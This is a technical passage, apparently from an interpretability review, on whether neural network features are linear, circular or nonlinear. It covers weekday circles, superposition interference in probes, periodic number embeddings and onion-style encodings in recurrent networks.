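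They then changed the activations on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of equal size along the early-to-late direction outside the plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore doesn't seem to use small shifts within the plane to predict the time.

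Another possibility is that points between two days represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved inwards along what they call a spoke, the line from the centre to one of the days. At an even split between two days, the activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain, but its angle from the nearest spoke was no larger.

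When the authors moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, its effect on the model's later layers also changed unevenly, little near each day and rapidly between days. They caution that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, and that part of the pattern comes from the model's tendency to output the weekday names themselves.

These results favour seven discrete states over a continuous ring, at least in Llama. They don't show that all circular features are discrete. Weekdays are seven separate words, so they are among the concepts least likely to fill the gaps between states on the ring. Continuous concepts such as colour are left to future work.

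### Can many single directions replace the circle?

Olah raises a more basic objection. If scaling a feature's vector changes only its strength, each point on a circle defines a ray from the centre that behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, so the circle can be described as a collection of one-dimensional features. Olah thinks this is probably possible for any multidimensional feature.

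The usual reply is that no particular set of rays is special. A continuous circle has infinitely many, so choosing seven or seventy would be arbitrary, whereas two coordinates describe the whole circle. But this reply is weaker for weekdays if the model only ever uses seven rays. The spokes that Gupta and colleagues found look very much like Olah's rays, including their shorter length when the model is less sure. The plane is still the more economical explanation, because a list of seven separate features doesn't explain why Monday's direction is close to Tuesday's and far from Thursday's.

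Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that representations consist of one-dimensional "atoms". They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms from a fixed list, with non-negative strengths, and that one can recover the strengths from the activation. They prove that the list is essentially unique if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Any shorter list would need to use at least $2K$ of its atoms for some inputs.

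The theory predicts that larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms found by smaller ones. To test this, they trained autoencoders of many sizes on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This is good evidence that many directions are stable, and it counts against the idea that dictionary entries are arbitrary, but some concepts could still work differently.

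The theory's assumptions also limit how it can describe a circle. To make strengths recoverable, it requires that no combination of up to $2K$ atoms comes close to cancelling out. Three directions in a plane can always cancel, so with $K$ of at least two, seven weekday atoms can't all lie in one plane. The uniqueness proof doesn't settle how to describe weekdays either, because it requires atoms to appear in every combination, and a weekday token normally names only one day.

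In any case, redescribing the circle does not help a single-direction probe, because the points stay where they are.

### Why the search may have missed features

Later work suggests that grouping dictionary entries by direction is a poor way to find multidimensional features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a dictionary can cover a curved feature. In capture, one small group of entries covers every point. In shattering, different entries cover different regions. In dilution, a large and overlapping set of entries covers the feature.

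In experiments on synthetic data, the number of entries active at once largely determined which of these occurred. Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B tested five kinds of autoencoder on concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries had passed the dimension of the feature, which is the pattern expected from dilution.

Entries that cover different parts of a circle need not point in similar directions, and entries that span a plane efficiently may be at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared several ways of grouping entries for days, colours and temperatures. Grouping by similarity of direction failed to recover the groups. Statistics about which entries are active together did much better, including an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of entries promotes or suppresses each other after allowing for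 how often each is active. The test was small, with only three entries per concept. But the Ising method also found a feature that Bhalla and colleagues had not been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The earlier search may therefore have found few circles more because of its clustering method than because the models contain few.

There is also a mathematical reason for the scattering. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that if at most $k$ entries can be active for a $d$-dimensional feature of radius $t$, and $k$ is less than $d$, the number of entries needed for an error of at most $\epsilon$ grows at least in proportion to

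$$\left(\frac{t}{\epsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

Approximating a circle with an error below a tenth of its radius takes 32 entries if only one can be active at a time, with a non-negative strength. If two can be active at once, three entries in the plane reproduce the circle exactly.

Their alternative learns groups of directions and applies the sparsity penalty to whole groups, so an active group can use all its dimensions freely. In Mistral 7B, an ordinary autoencoder represented months mainly with 12 entries, while this method mainly used two groups, one of which contained the full ring in calendar order. In GPT-2, the groups described families of concepts better but reconstructed activations less accurately. Because the method assumes subspaces, the ring it finds is a tidier description of months but not independent evidence that they are irreducible.

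The same caution applies to *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), which divides activation space into up to 32,000 regions, each with a centre and a ten-dimensional subspace for variation around it. It models the activations in each region as a Gaussian, which is always separable under the definition above. The method can find useful subspaces, but it doesn't test whether they are irreducible.

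### Statistical and causal definitions

Both indices depend not only on the network but also on how often the values occur in the data. Two features that a model handles separately will look inseparable if they are strongly linked in the text. Conversely, a model might always use latitude and longitude together, for example to compute distances, even if they were statistically independent.

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a causal definition. A subspace qualifies if replacing the part of an activation that lies in it with the corresponding part from another prompt always makes the model give the other prompt's answer. It is multidimensional if no qualifying subspace has fewer dimensions, and reducible if it splits into perpendicular parts that act separately. They chose the statistical definition because the causal one needs a particular set of prompts, so it doesn't suit an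 open-ended search. They also intervened on the weekday and month circles, which gives more direct evidence about what the model uses.

If a subspace steers a model better than a single direction, that does not by itself show that the concept needs several dimensions. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of steering models towards concepts such as animals, countries and days. Subspaces offset from zero by the concept's average activation worked more reliably than single directions, but most of the advantage came from the offset, not from the choice of directions.

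### When is "it lies in a subspace" a real claim?

The original hypothesis of one direction per feature was easy to refute, because a single concept that needed two dimensions would count against it. If a feature can be a line, a plane or a curve in any number of dimensions, almost any discovery can be counted as a feature, and the claim that networks are built from features predicts very little.

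The claim that the seven days of the week lie in a plane is informative because it could be false. Any three of them lie in a plane, but the other four could easily fall outside it. By contrast, seven points never span more than six dimensions, so the days would lie in a six-dimensional subspace even if the network had placed them at random. The twelve months could span up to eleven dimensions, and the corresponding claim is that they lie in two.

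Real centroids never fit a plane exactly, so we should measure how much of their spread the best-fitting plane contains. Seven random points in a space of thousands of dimensions would be almost equally far apart, so even the best plane would contain only slightly more than a third of their spread. A plane that contains 40% is therefore weak evidence for a two-dimensional feature, but 90% would be strong evidence.

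The order of the points is a further check. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a ring, if rotations and reflections count as the same, and about 20 million ways to arrange twelve months. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that, for each weekday ring they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven centroids followed calendar order. Random placement would be very unlikely to produce this order, although patterns in how words occur together might.

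Whether a feature counts as irreducible also depends on the choice of subspace. In their main plane, the weekdays have a mixture index of about 2/7. But the seven weekday centroids in Llama span six dimensions, the most that seven points can span, and in that larger space a hyperplane can pass through six of them and miss only the seventh. The index then rises to 6/7, the same as for dog breeds. Without noise, this happens however little the centroids vary along the extra four dimensions, because the width of the band shrinks along with the distances.

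In real activations, noise blurs a feature's smallest dimensions, so the number of dimensions it appears to have depends on how large they are relative to the noise. Olah warns against dismissing these small dimensions as noise, since a network may need them to keep neighbouring values distinct. "The weekday feature is two-dimensional and irreducible" therefore means that a plane contains most of the differences between days, and that the remaining dimensions are too small or too noisy to separate each day from the others.

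## What error would superposition produce instead?

Under superposition, a probe's errors come from other features active at the same time, not from the shape of the concept. A short calculation gives their size and pattern.

### The interference term

If features combine by addition, the activation is $x = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its direction. Garg and colleagues use this to split the reading of a probe $b_i$ for feature $i$ into two parts:

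$$b_i \cdot x = z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

If we scale the probe so that $b_i \cdot a_i = 1$, the first term is the value we want. The sum is the interference. Feature $j$ raises the reading if $b_i \cdot a_j$ is positive, lowers it if the product is negative, and has no effect if the two directions are perpendicular.

Suppose the activation has 4,096 dimensions, a typical size, and every feature has a random direction of length 1. Suppose also that the probe points along its own feature, so that $b_i = a_i$. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero and has variance $1/d$, so a typical overlap here is 1/64. If $k$ other features are active with strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the noise has variance of about $k/4096$. This matters only if the active features differ between inputs, because features that were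 always active would add a fixed amount, which the probe's constant would remove.

We can now ask how much interference would do as much damage as the noise-free circle of weekdays, where R-squared is at most 0.66. If the feature's own value has variance 1 across inputs, the best rescaling of the probe gives

$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + k/4096}.$$

With 100 other features active, this value is 0.98. It falls to 0.66 only when about 2,070 are active, or about 1,380 if the researcher doesn't rescale the probe.

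Nobody knows how many features are active in a real activation, but most researchers assume far fewer than 2,000. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. With at most 32 active entries, the autoencoders reproduced 99.9% of the variance of the activations. This is limited evidence that few features are active, because a few very strong directions can account for most of the variance even when the reconstruction misses hundreds of weak features. Replacing the activations with these reconstructions did make the model's predictions somewhat worse.

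The figure of 2,070 also depends on all features having equal strength. The error depends on the sum of the squared strengths, so 21 features that are ten times as strong would produce the same error. Vompa found that the strengths in Qwen3-4B are very uneven, with a few extreme values.

R-squared also depends on how much the concept itself varies. A feature that is on for one input in a hundred has a variance of only 0.01, so about 20 active features are enough to lower its R-squared to 0.66. But a threshold halfway between "off" and "on" would still be seven standard deviations from either, and would almost never misclassify an input. A low R-squared for a rare feature is therefore poor evidence that a probe can't detect it.

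### What can training the probe fix?

A trained probe doesn't have to point along its feature's direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions overlap. Suppose the overlap is 0.5, so that

$$a_{\text{cat}} = (1,\,0), \qquad a_{\text{happy}} = (0.5,\,0.87).$$

A probe along the cat direction reads 0.5 too high whenever "happy" is active with strength 1. The probe $(1, -0.58)$ is perpendicular to "happy", which removes this error, and it still reads "cat" at full strength. However, its weight vector is longer, which increases the noise variance from all other random features by a third.

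The weights of a good probe may therefore differ a lot from the direction in which the network stores the feature. Garg and colleagues prove that the two can even be almost perpendicular, although this requires long vectors.

Tilting the probe works well against a few strong features. If the 20 strongest interfering directions are random, a probe in 4,096 dimensions can be perpendicular to all of them and lose only about 0.5% of its squared length. So the 21 very strong features in the example above would ruin a fixed probe but hardly affect a well-trained one.

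Many weak features are harder to deal with. Suppose there are $m$ features in total, in random directions and all equally likely to be active. If $m$ is no larger than $d$, a probe with unlimited training data can cancel all the interference. If $m$ is larger, the best noise variance is approximately

$$\frac{k}{d}\left(1-\frac{d}{m}\right).$$

With 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, training the probe halves the noise variance. With a million features, training removes only 0.4% of the variance, because the probe has too few weights to cancel so many directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a matching limit for reading all $m$ features at once from $d$ dimensions. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average R-squared of the best linear readouts is at most $d/m$.

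Real features don't have random directions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how some related features overlap in a way that makes each easier to read. A trained probe can also use features that merely tend to occur with the concept, which raises its score on text like its training data but can cause errors on other text.

### Represented linearly but not readable linearly

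Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a network needs to store $m$ features if at most $k$ are active at once. The number depends on what has to read the features.

If the reader can use any method, earlier results in compressed sensing (the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a number of dimensions of order $k\log(m/k)$ is enough to recover every feature exactly. If the reader must use one fixed weighted sum per feature, and every reading must be within some tolerance $\epsilon$, then $k^2\log m$ is enough, up to a constant that depends on $\epsilon$. Garg and colleagues also prove that one cannot do much better, since linear reading needs at least on the order of

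$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions. This puts a number on the gap between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly.

The $k^2$ comes from assuming the worst case, in which all $k$ active features push a reading in the same direction. Each overlap must then be below $\epsilon/k$ to keep the total error below $\epsilon$. The largest overlap among $m$ random directions is roughly $\sqrt{(\log m)/d}$, so $d$ must be of order $k^2\log m/\epsilon^2$.

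The harder part of the proof rules out more elaborate arrangements, including ones in which probes and features have different directions. It uses the table of all products $b_i\cdot a_j$, whose entries must be near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. With too few dimensions, some off-diagonal entries must be large, and this holds within every sufficiently large subset of the features. A counting argument then shows that at least one probe has large overlaps with at least $2k$ features. At least $k$ of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with those $k$ features active pushes the probe's reading beyond the tolerance.

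For plausible numbers, linear reading requires many more dimensions than nonlinear reading. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million concepts with 100 active at once. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 20,000 dimensions for linear reading and about 920 for nonlinear reading. An activation with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two.

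A linear probe on such an activation can still work. The theorem requires accurate readings of every feature on every possible combination of features, whereas a researcher usually probes for one concept on ordinary inputs. With 100 features active in random directions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.16, so the reading of any one feature is off by more than 0.5 on only about one input in 700. Reading all million features at once is much harder, because on a typical input about 700 inactive features would have readings above 0.5, compared with the 100 features that are active.

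Vompa's main result formalizes the same distinction. If the directions are random and we accept a small chance of failure on any given input, on the order of $k\log m$ dimensions are enough for linear reading too. The $k^2$ is needed only to guarantee that reading works even for the worst combination.

### Why a nonlinear probe can win

Under superposition, a small neural network should read a concept better than a linear probe does, even if every feature is stored along its own direction. So this result alone doesn't show that the encoding is nonlinear, though researchers often take it as evidence that it is.

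A nonlinear method can identify which other features are active and remove their effects. Matching pursuit, for example, measures every feature, subtracts the strongest one's contribution from the activation, and measures the rest again. Each correct subtraction reduces the interference. A single weighted sum can't do this because its weights stay the same whichever features are active.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data built with a linear encoding. They mixed up to 10,000 concepts into fewer dimensions and asked whether one particular concept's value was above 0.5. With up to 500 concepts, a linear probe was right on 83% of the combinations of concepts that appeared only in the test, and a sparse-coding method that learned the directions from data was right on 92%. With more concepts, the sparse-coding method fell behind the linear probe. When it was given the true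 directions, it scored about 97% regardless of the number of concepts, so its advantage depends on finding the directions.

The gain was much smaller on a real model. Across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% and a linear probe 95.6%. Interference doesn't seem to lower linear probes' scores much on these tasks. However, the tasks all use familiar kinds of text, and no standard test holds out chosen combinations of concepts in natural language.

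Adding a simple nonlinearity to the end of a linear probe does not close the theoretical gap. Garg and colleagues show that the same near-$k^2$ requirement applies to yes/no classifiers with any threshold and to weighted sums followed by an increasing function.

A nonlinear probe can also fail under superposition. Suppose three features lie in a plane at 120° to one another. If only one is active, replacing negative readings with zero recovers it exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, so the activation is the same as if none were active, and no probe can tell the two inputs apart.

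### Signs of interference

Interference and a flattened circle can produce the same R-squared but very different errors. These differences follow from the formulas, but researchers have not tested them directly enough.

On the ideal weekday circle, the error depends only on the day. The probe always reads Monday as 2.00, which is higher than its reading for Tuesday or Wednesday. Suppose instead that the day's number lies along one direction, with enough interference to give the same R-squared of 0.66. Least squares shrinks the readings towards the middle, so Monday averages 1.01 and Sunday 4.99. The averages stay in calendar order, 0.66 apart, and individual readings scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of about 0.94. Whether the probe reads a particular Monday as high or low depends on what else is in the sentence.

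A researcher can therefore learn more by plotting the average reading for each day than from R-squared alone. But shrinkage also makes Monday read too high and Sunday too low, so looking only for errors that vary with the day would be misleading.

Some related evidence suggests that errors follow particular combinations of features. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They estimated a direction for each word's concept and measured how much the directions overlapped. Within each model, commands whose concepts overlapped more tended to produce more errors. They found a similar pattern in large language models on questions that combine two facts and on recalling facts in different languages. This is a correlation, and the errors were the models' own rather than a probe's,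 but it is what one would expect if overlapping features interfere with each other.

Interference should also shrink in plainer sentences, where fewer features are active. If half as many are active, the noise variance halves, and an R-squared of 0.66 rises to 0.80 after refitting. A probe on an ideal circle would stay at 0.66 regardless of how many other features are active. Changing the sentence may also change how the model represents the day, which would confound the comparison.

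Averaging has a similar effect. Interference shifts individual activations but not the centroids, provided the other features are equally common with every value of the concept. Averaging 100 varied sentences for each day would cut the noise variance to a hundredth and raise the R-squared to 0.995. If the days lie on a circle, their centroids do too, so averaging doesn't raise the maximum R-squared a single direction can reach.

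This test should use the direction already fitted to individual activations, not a new one fitted to the centroids. With only seven points in thousands of dimensions, some direction will usually fit any seven labels, so a good fit to the centroids would prove nothing. Averaging also fails to remove features that are correlated with particular days, which complicates the test. If sentences about Saturday often mention sport, for example, the sport feature will remain in Saturday's centroid.

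### Periodic signals that a probe can't read

Circular structure and noise can occur together, and then a clear circle among the averages may be useless for reading individual cases. For example, an LSTM's number embeddings had a strong period-ten signal, but Fu and colleagues could not read the last digit from them.

When the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 are taken in order, the strength of their variation spikes at periods of two, five and ten. These spikes appeared in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, several recurrent designs and two older sets of word embeddings. Even the counts of how often each number appears in the training text had them, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

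To see whether the spikes make the last digit readable, Fu and colleagues trained models on the same roughly ten billion tokens of web text and fitted multiclass linear probes to the embeddings. They scored the probes by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification:

| Embeddings | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
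| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| Number frequencies alone | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM used a different training algorithm from the transformer in the table, but this doesn't explain the gap, because a transformer trained with the LSTM's algorithm still scored 72 on the last digit.

Too few dimensions can't be the explanation either, because a probe with ten classes can use up to nine dimensions, more than enough for a circle. The transformer's kappa of 85 for the last digit means 87% accuracy, and the last digit determines the remainder after division by five. But a probe trained directly on that remainder scored a kappa of only 64, or 71% accuracy. With only five classes, it has to put 2 and 7 in the same class, although they are on opposite sides of the main circle of ten digits.

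### Why the spikes are not enough

The theorem behind this result compares two kinds of spread. Let $N$ be the number of integers and $T$ the period, and sort the integers into $T$ classes by their remainder after division by $T$. The between-class scatter $S_B$ measures how far the class centroids are from the overall mean. The within-class scatter $S_W$ measures how far individual numbers are from their own centroid. Fu and colleagues show that

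$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N},$$

where $\Phi_T$ is the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the scatter over all dimensions. The spikes therefore describe the centroids and nothing else.

If $\Phi_T$ is zero, all the centroids coincide and, according to the theorem, no linear probe can beat guessing. This is true of probes trained by logistic regression, which the experiments use, because their best weights are then zero, but some other thresholds can do better. For example, if the even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2 and the odd ones at 1, 1 and −2, both centroids are at zero, but a threshold at zero classifies four of the six numbers correctly.

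The theorem's other half is more important here. However large $\Phi_T$ is, there are embeddings for which no linear classifier does more than slightly better than guessing. The proof places each number $n$ on a line at

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B\,\lfloor n/T\rfloor.$$

For $T = 10$, the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. If $B$ is small, the numbers form ten separate bands, one for each last digit. If $B$ is more than nine times $A$, the numbers lie in their usual order, and the last digits repeat from 0 to 9 along the line. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut a line into at most ten intervals, so with 1,000 numbers its accuracy is at most 10.9%. Yet $\Phi_{10}$ is the same in both cases because it does not depend on $B$.

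Whether a probe works depends on the two kinds of scatter along the same direction. The Fisher ratio is the largest value of between-class scatter divided by within-class scatter over all directions $v$, and it satisfies

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N\,(T-1)\,\lambda_{\max}(S_W)} \;\le\; \max_v \frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v} \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\,\lambda_{\min}(S_W)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the within-class variances along the directions of most and least scatter. In the LSTM, the first was 8,569 times the second. For the last digit, the upper bound is therefore about 77,000 times the lower one, and the power spectrum can't show where between them the true ratio lies. The measured ratio was about a hundredth of the transformer's, because much of the LSTM's periodic signal lay along directions where numbers with the same last digit also differ a lot.

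Adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input forward alongside its output, cut the LSTM's figure from 8,569 to 1,048. Kappa rose from about zero to 85 for odd or even and to 39 for the last digit.

The training text also matters. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn in proportion to its frequency, a transformer still developed the spikes, but probes on it did no better than chance. When they swapped in sequences of numbers from other documents, kappa for the last digit was 29. A model can therefore learn the spikes from number frequencies alone, but it needs the connection between numbers and their contexts for probes to read the digits well.

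This failure is not typical of large language models. In the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, kappa for the last digit was at least 99.

### Scatter is not always interference

Within-class scatter includes every difference between inputs that share a value. Interference is only the part that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with the probe. In the LSTM, the individual numbers overlap even though the centroids are apart, but that isn't enough to conclude that interference is the cause.

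These embeddings are the same in every sentence, so the surrounding words can't interfere. Other properties of the number could, such as its size or how common it is. But scatter may also come from random variation left over from training, or from the network representing the same digit differently in different numbers. The Fisher ratio doesn't separate these causes. Fu and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's embeddings contain little beyond each number's frequency, in which case there may be hardly any digit information for interference to hide.

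The line in their proof shows that scatter need not be random noise. When $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, the formula gives $e(n) = n$, the number line. Numbers ending in 9 are then on average nine higher than those ending in 0, so the centroids differ, but 19 is next to 20 and far from 989. All the scatter within a class comes from the number's size, which the line represents perfectly, so collecting more examples would not make the last digit readable.

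To attribute scatter to interference, a researcher has to connect the errors to particular features. If $b_i \cdot a_j$ is 0.2 for some other feature, the reading should rise by 0.2 whenever that feature goes from 0 to 1 and everything else stays the same, whatever the value of the concept. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preceding words shift the activations of all seven weekdays together, which fits this description. The scatter that remained after Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift could have any of these causes.

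## What would a truly nonlinear encoding look like?

If a network represented the same digit differently in different numbers, the resulting scatter would be a sign of a nonlinear encoding, not of interference or a circle flattened onto a line. In a nonlinear encoding, features don't add, a feature's scale doesn't reflect its strength, or no small linear subspace holds the concept's value.

Addition is easy to test for two yes/no features, A and B. Average the activations for each of the four combinations and compute

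$$\delta = h_{\text{both}} - h_{A\text{ only}} - h_{B\text{ only}} + h_{\text{neither}}.$$

If the features add, and other features are equally common in all four groups, $\delta$ is zero and the four averages form a parallelogram.

### Two features on one axis

A small text classifier, built as a teaching puzzle, fails this test. It answers eight yes/no questions about a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or a country. In one 64-dimensional hidden layer, linear probes recovered seven of the eight answers with an AUC of at least 0.995. The linear probe for countries had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, but a small neural network reached 0.99.

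The classifier stores food and country along nearly the same axis. The sign of a text's position on that axis shows whether it mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country. Squaring the food probe's output separates texts that mention a country from those that don't, with an AUC of 0.98. All four combinations of food and country are about equally common in the data, so a correlation between the two doesn't explain this result.

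An idealised version uses four positions on the axis:

| | No country | Country |
|---|---|---|
| No food | −3 | −1 |
| Food | 3 | 1 |

Mentioning a country raises the position by 2 if the text doesn't mention food and lowers it by 2 if it does. No single vector can therefore represent "country", and $\delta$ is −4. Texts with and without a country both average zero, so the best linear fit has an R-squared of zero. The next layer can still detect whether the text mentions a country, using two neurons to compute the distance from zero as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$.

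The network that stored A minus B in one number also needed a nonlinear readout, but its features did add. Here they don't.

This example comes from a puzzle that required a feature linear probes miss, so it doesn't show how common such encodings are. The puzzle's solver deliberately produced another one by training a similar classifier to hide countries from a linear probe. The probe's AUC fell to 0.52, while a neural network still reached 0.97. Texts that mentioned a country had split into two clusters, with the other texts between them.

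### Storing position as size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known example from ordinary training in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. After the last token, the memory vector has to contain the whole sequence. Networks with between 48 and 1,024 dimensions all learned the task with at least 95% accuracy.

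The paper first tested the hypothesis that each position had its own linear subspace. It ran a network on two sequences, replaced the contents of the hypothesized subspaces for some positions in one memory vector with those from the other, and checked whether the network then repeated the correct mixture of the two sequences. This failed for the smaller networks, so the paper tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, but these failed for the smallest two networks.

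Another possible explanation came from the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the memory. In the largest network, different dimensions closed sharply at different positions. In a 64-dimensional network, all the gates closed gradually together, so later tokens entered at a smaller scale. The researchers called this an onion representation, because each position is a layer at its own scale. To test it, they learned one vector per token and one set of scales per position. They then replaced a token by adding the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, scaled for that position.

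| Accuracy of intervention (%) | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace per pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success doesn't establish that a network relies on an onion. The evidence that the smallest networks rely on one is that the onion intervention works on them and both linear alternatives fail. Without the learned exponential decay, the onion intervention reached only 21%.

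### How an onion works

The authors also built a toy model that makes the mechanism clear. Leaving out the decoding machinery, its memory after reading tokens $i_1, \dots, i_L$ is

$$h = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,t-1} x_{i_t}, \qquad \gamma = 0.4,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$. Because $\gamma$ is below one half, each token outweighs all the later ones combined. The network outputs the strongest token, receives that output as its next input, and subtracts the token from memory. The second token is then the strongest, and so on. The ninth token is stored at about 1/1,500 of the size of the first.

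With only two symbols, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, a three-token sequence becomes the number ±1 ± 0.4 ± 0.16. From highest to lowest, the eight possible sequences are *aaa*, *aab*, *aba*, *abb*, *baa*, *bab*, *bba* and *bbb*. A threshold at zero identifies the first token. The second token changes three times along the line, so the best single threshold classifies it correctly in six of the eight sequences. The third changes seven times, and the best threshold gets five right. But if we identify the first token and subtract its ±1, the sign of the remainder gives the second token.

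This model still adds its token vectors together. But the vectors for *a* in second place and *a* in third place have the same direction and different lengths, so length encodes position instead of feature strength, and no position has a subspace to itself. This encoding is also the limiting case of superposition, since features that share a direction overlap completely.

Probe results from the real 64-dimensional networks fit this account. A linear probe that predicted all positions at once was 1% accurate, and a neural network doing the same was only 4% accurate. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time reached 97%.

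Lack of space may encourage onions, because 30 symbols in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions in a linear code but only 30 in an onion. Space can't be the whole explanation, though, because GRUs of the same size that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence learned the task perfectly, and a linear probe on them was 89% accurate. Without that feedback, the network has no easy way to remove each symbol from the onion after producing it.

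### Are there onions in language models?

Csordás and colleagues thought that similar encodings might arise in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, but did not test this. Little evidence has appeared since. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on Mamba, a state-space model, and Pythia, a transformer. The representations in the two models' middle layers matched almost completely. But a sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of fixed directions, so it could easily miss an onion encoding in either model.

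*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) says there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation for a variable in its computation. Atticus Geiger had also co-written the earlier onion paper. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists onions only in GRUs, though it classes GPT-2 Large's representation of the word "an" as nonlinear in a different way.

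### Combinations that become readable by accident

Many encodings depart from addition only slightly, less than the food-and-country puzzle does, and exclusive-or (XOR) labels are sensitive to these small departures. The XOR of A and B is true when exactly one of the two is true. If A and B add and all four combinations are equally common, the "true" and "false" groups have the same centroid, so the best linear fit to the XOR has an R-squared of zero. A threshold can still get three of the four combinations right by separating "A or B" from "neither", so only accuracy above 75% is evidence that XOR itself is linearly readable.

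Linear probes on Llama 2 13B can still read XORs that have no obvious use for the model, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated words appears in a text. On another model, however, probes scored above 90% on two separate properties but no more than 75% on their XOR.

One neuron is enough to make an XOR readable. If $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $n = \max(0, a+b-1)$ is active only when both are 1, and

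$$\text{XOR}(a,b) = a + b - 2n.$$

The network may use that neuron for something else. Even a weak interaction between $a$ and $b$ is enough to make their XOR linearly readable. Suppose the activation contains $a$, $b$ and a third coordinate equal to $0.1ab$. The weights 1, 1 and −20 then give the XOR exactly. The large weight also magnifies noise, so an error of 0.01 in each coordinate becomes an error of about 0.2 in the reading.

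Such interactions arise easily. If two features share an attention head or a neuron with a limited response, the presence of one slightly changes how the network writes the other. Networks with random weights can also make XORs readable. A readable XOR is therefore weak evidence that a model computed it for a purpose, and a small $\delta$ is weak evidence of a nonlinear code. The size of $\delta$ relative to the features' own vectors is more informative than whether $\delta$ is exactly zero.

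The number of dimensions also limits how many combinations linear probes can read. The XOR of several features is true when an odd number of them are true. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that reading every such XOR of $n$ independent features perfectly with linear probes requires at least $2^{n/2}-1$ dimensions. An activation with 4,096 dimensions could therefore allow this for at most 24 features.

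### Is a circle linear?

XOR also explains how one encoding can look linear or nonlinear depending on the label. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and co-authors on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The transformer represented ownership linearly, and colour seemed nonlinear because it is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is. A disc is black if exactly one of "it belongs to the player about to move" and "White is about to move" is true.

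A circle raises the same problem. Turning two coordinates into an angle is nonlinear, so the circle is linear only if its cosine and sine count as what the network represents. Lee and colleagues propose a definition that makes this choice explicit. A feature is linearly represented at a particular place in a model, on particular data, if some set of weighted sums plus constants predicts a chosen target within a chosen error. On the ideal weekday circle, the day's number does not meet this definition when the allowed error is small, but the cosine and sine meet it with no error, as does the day treated as one of seven categories.

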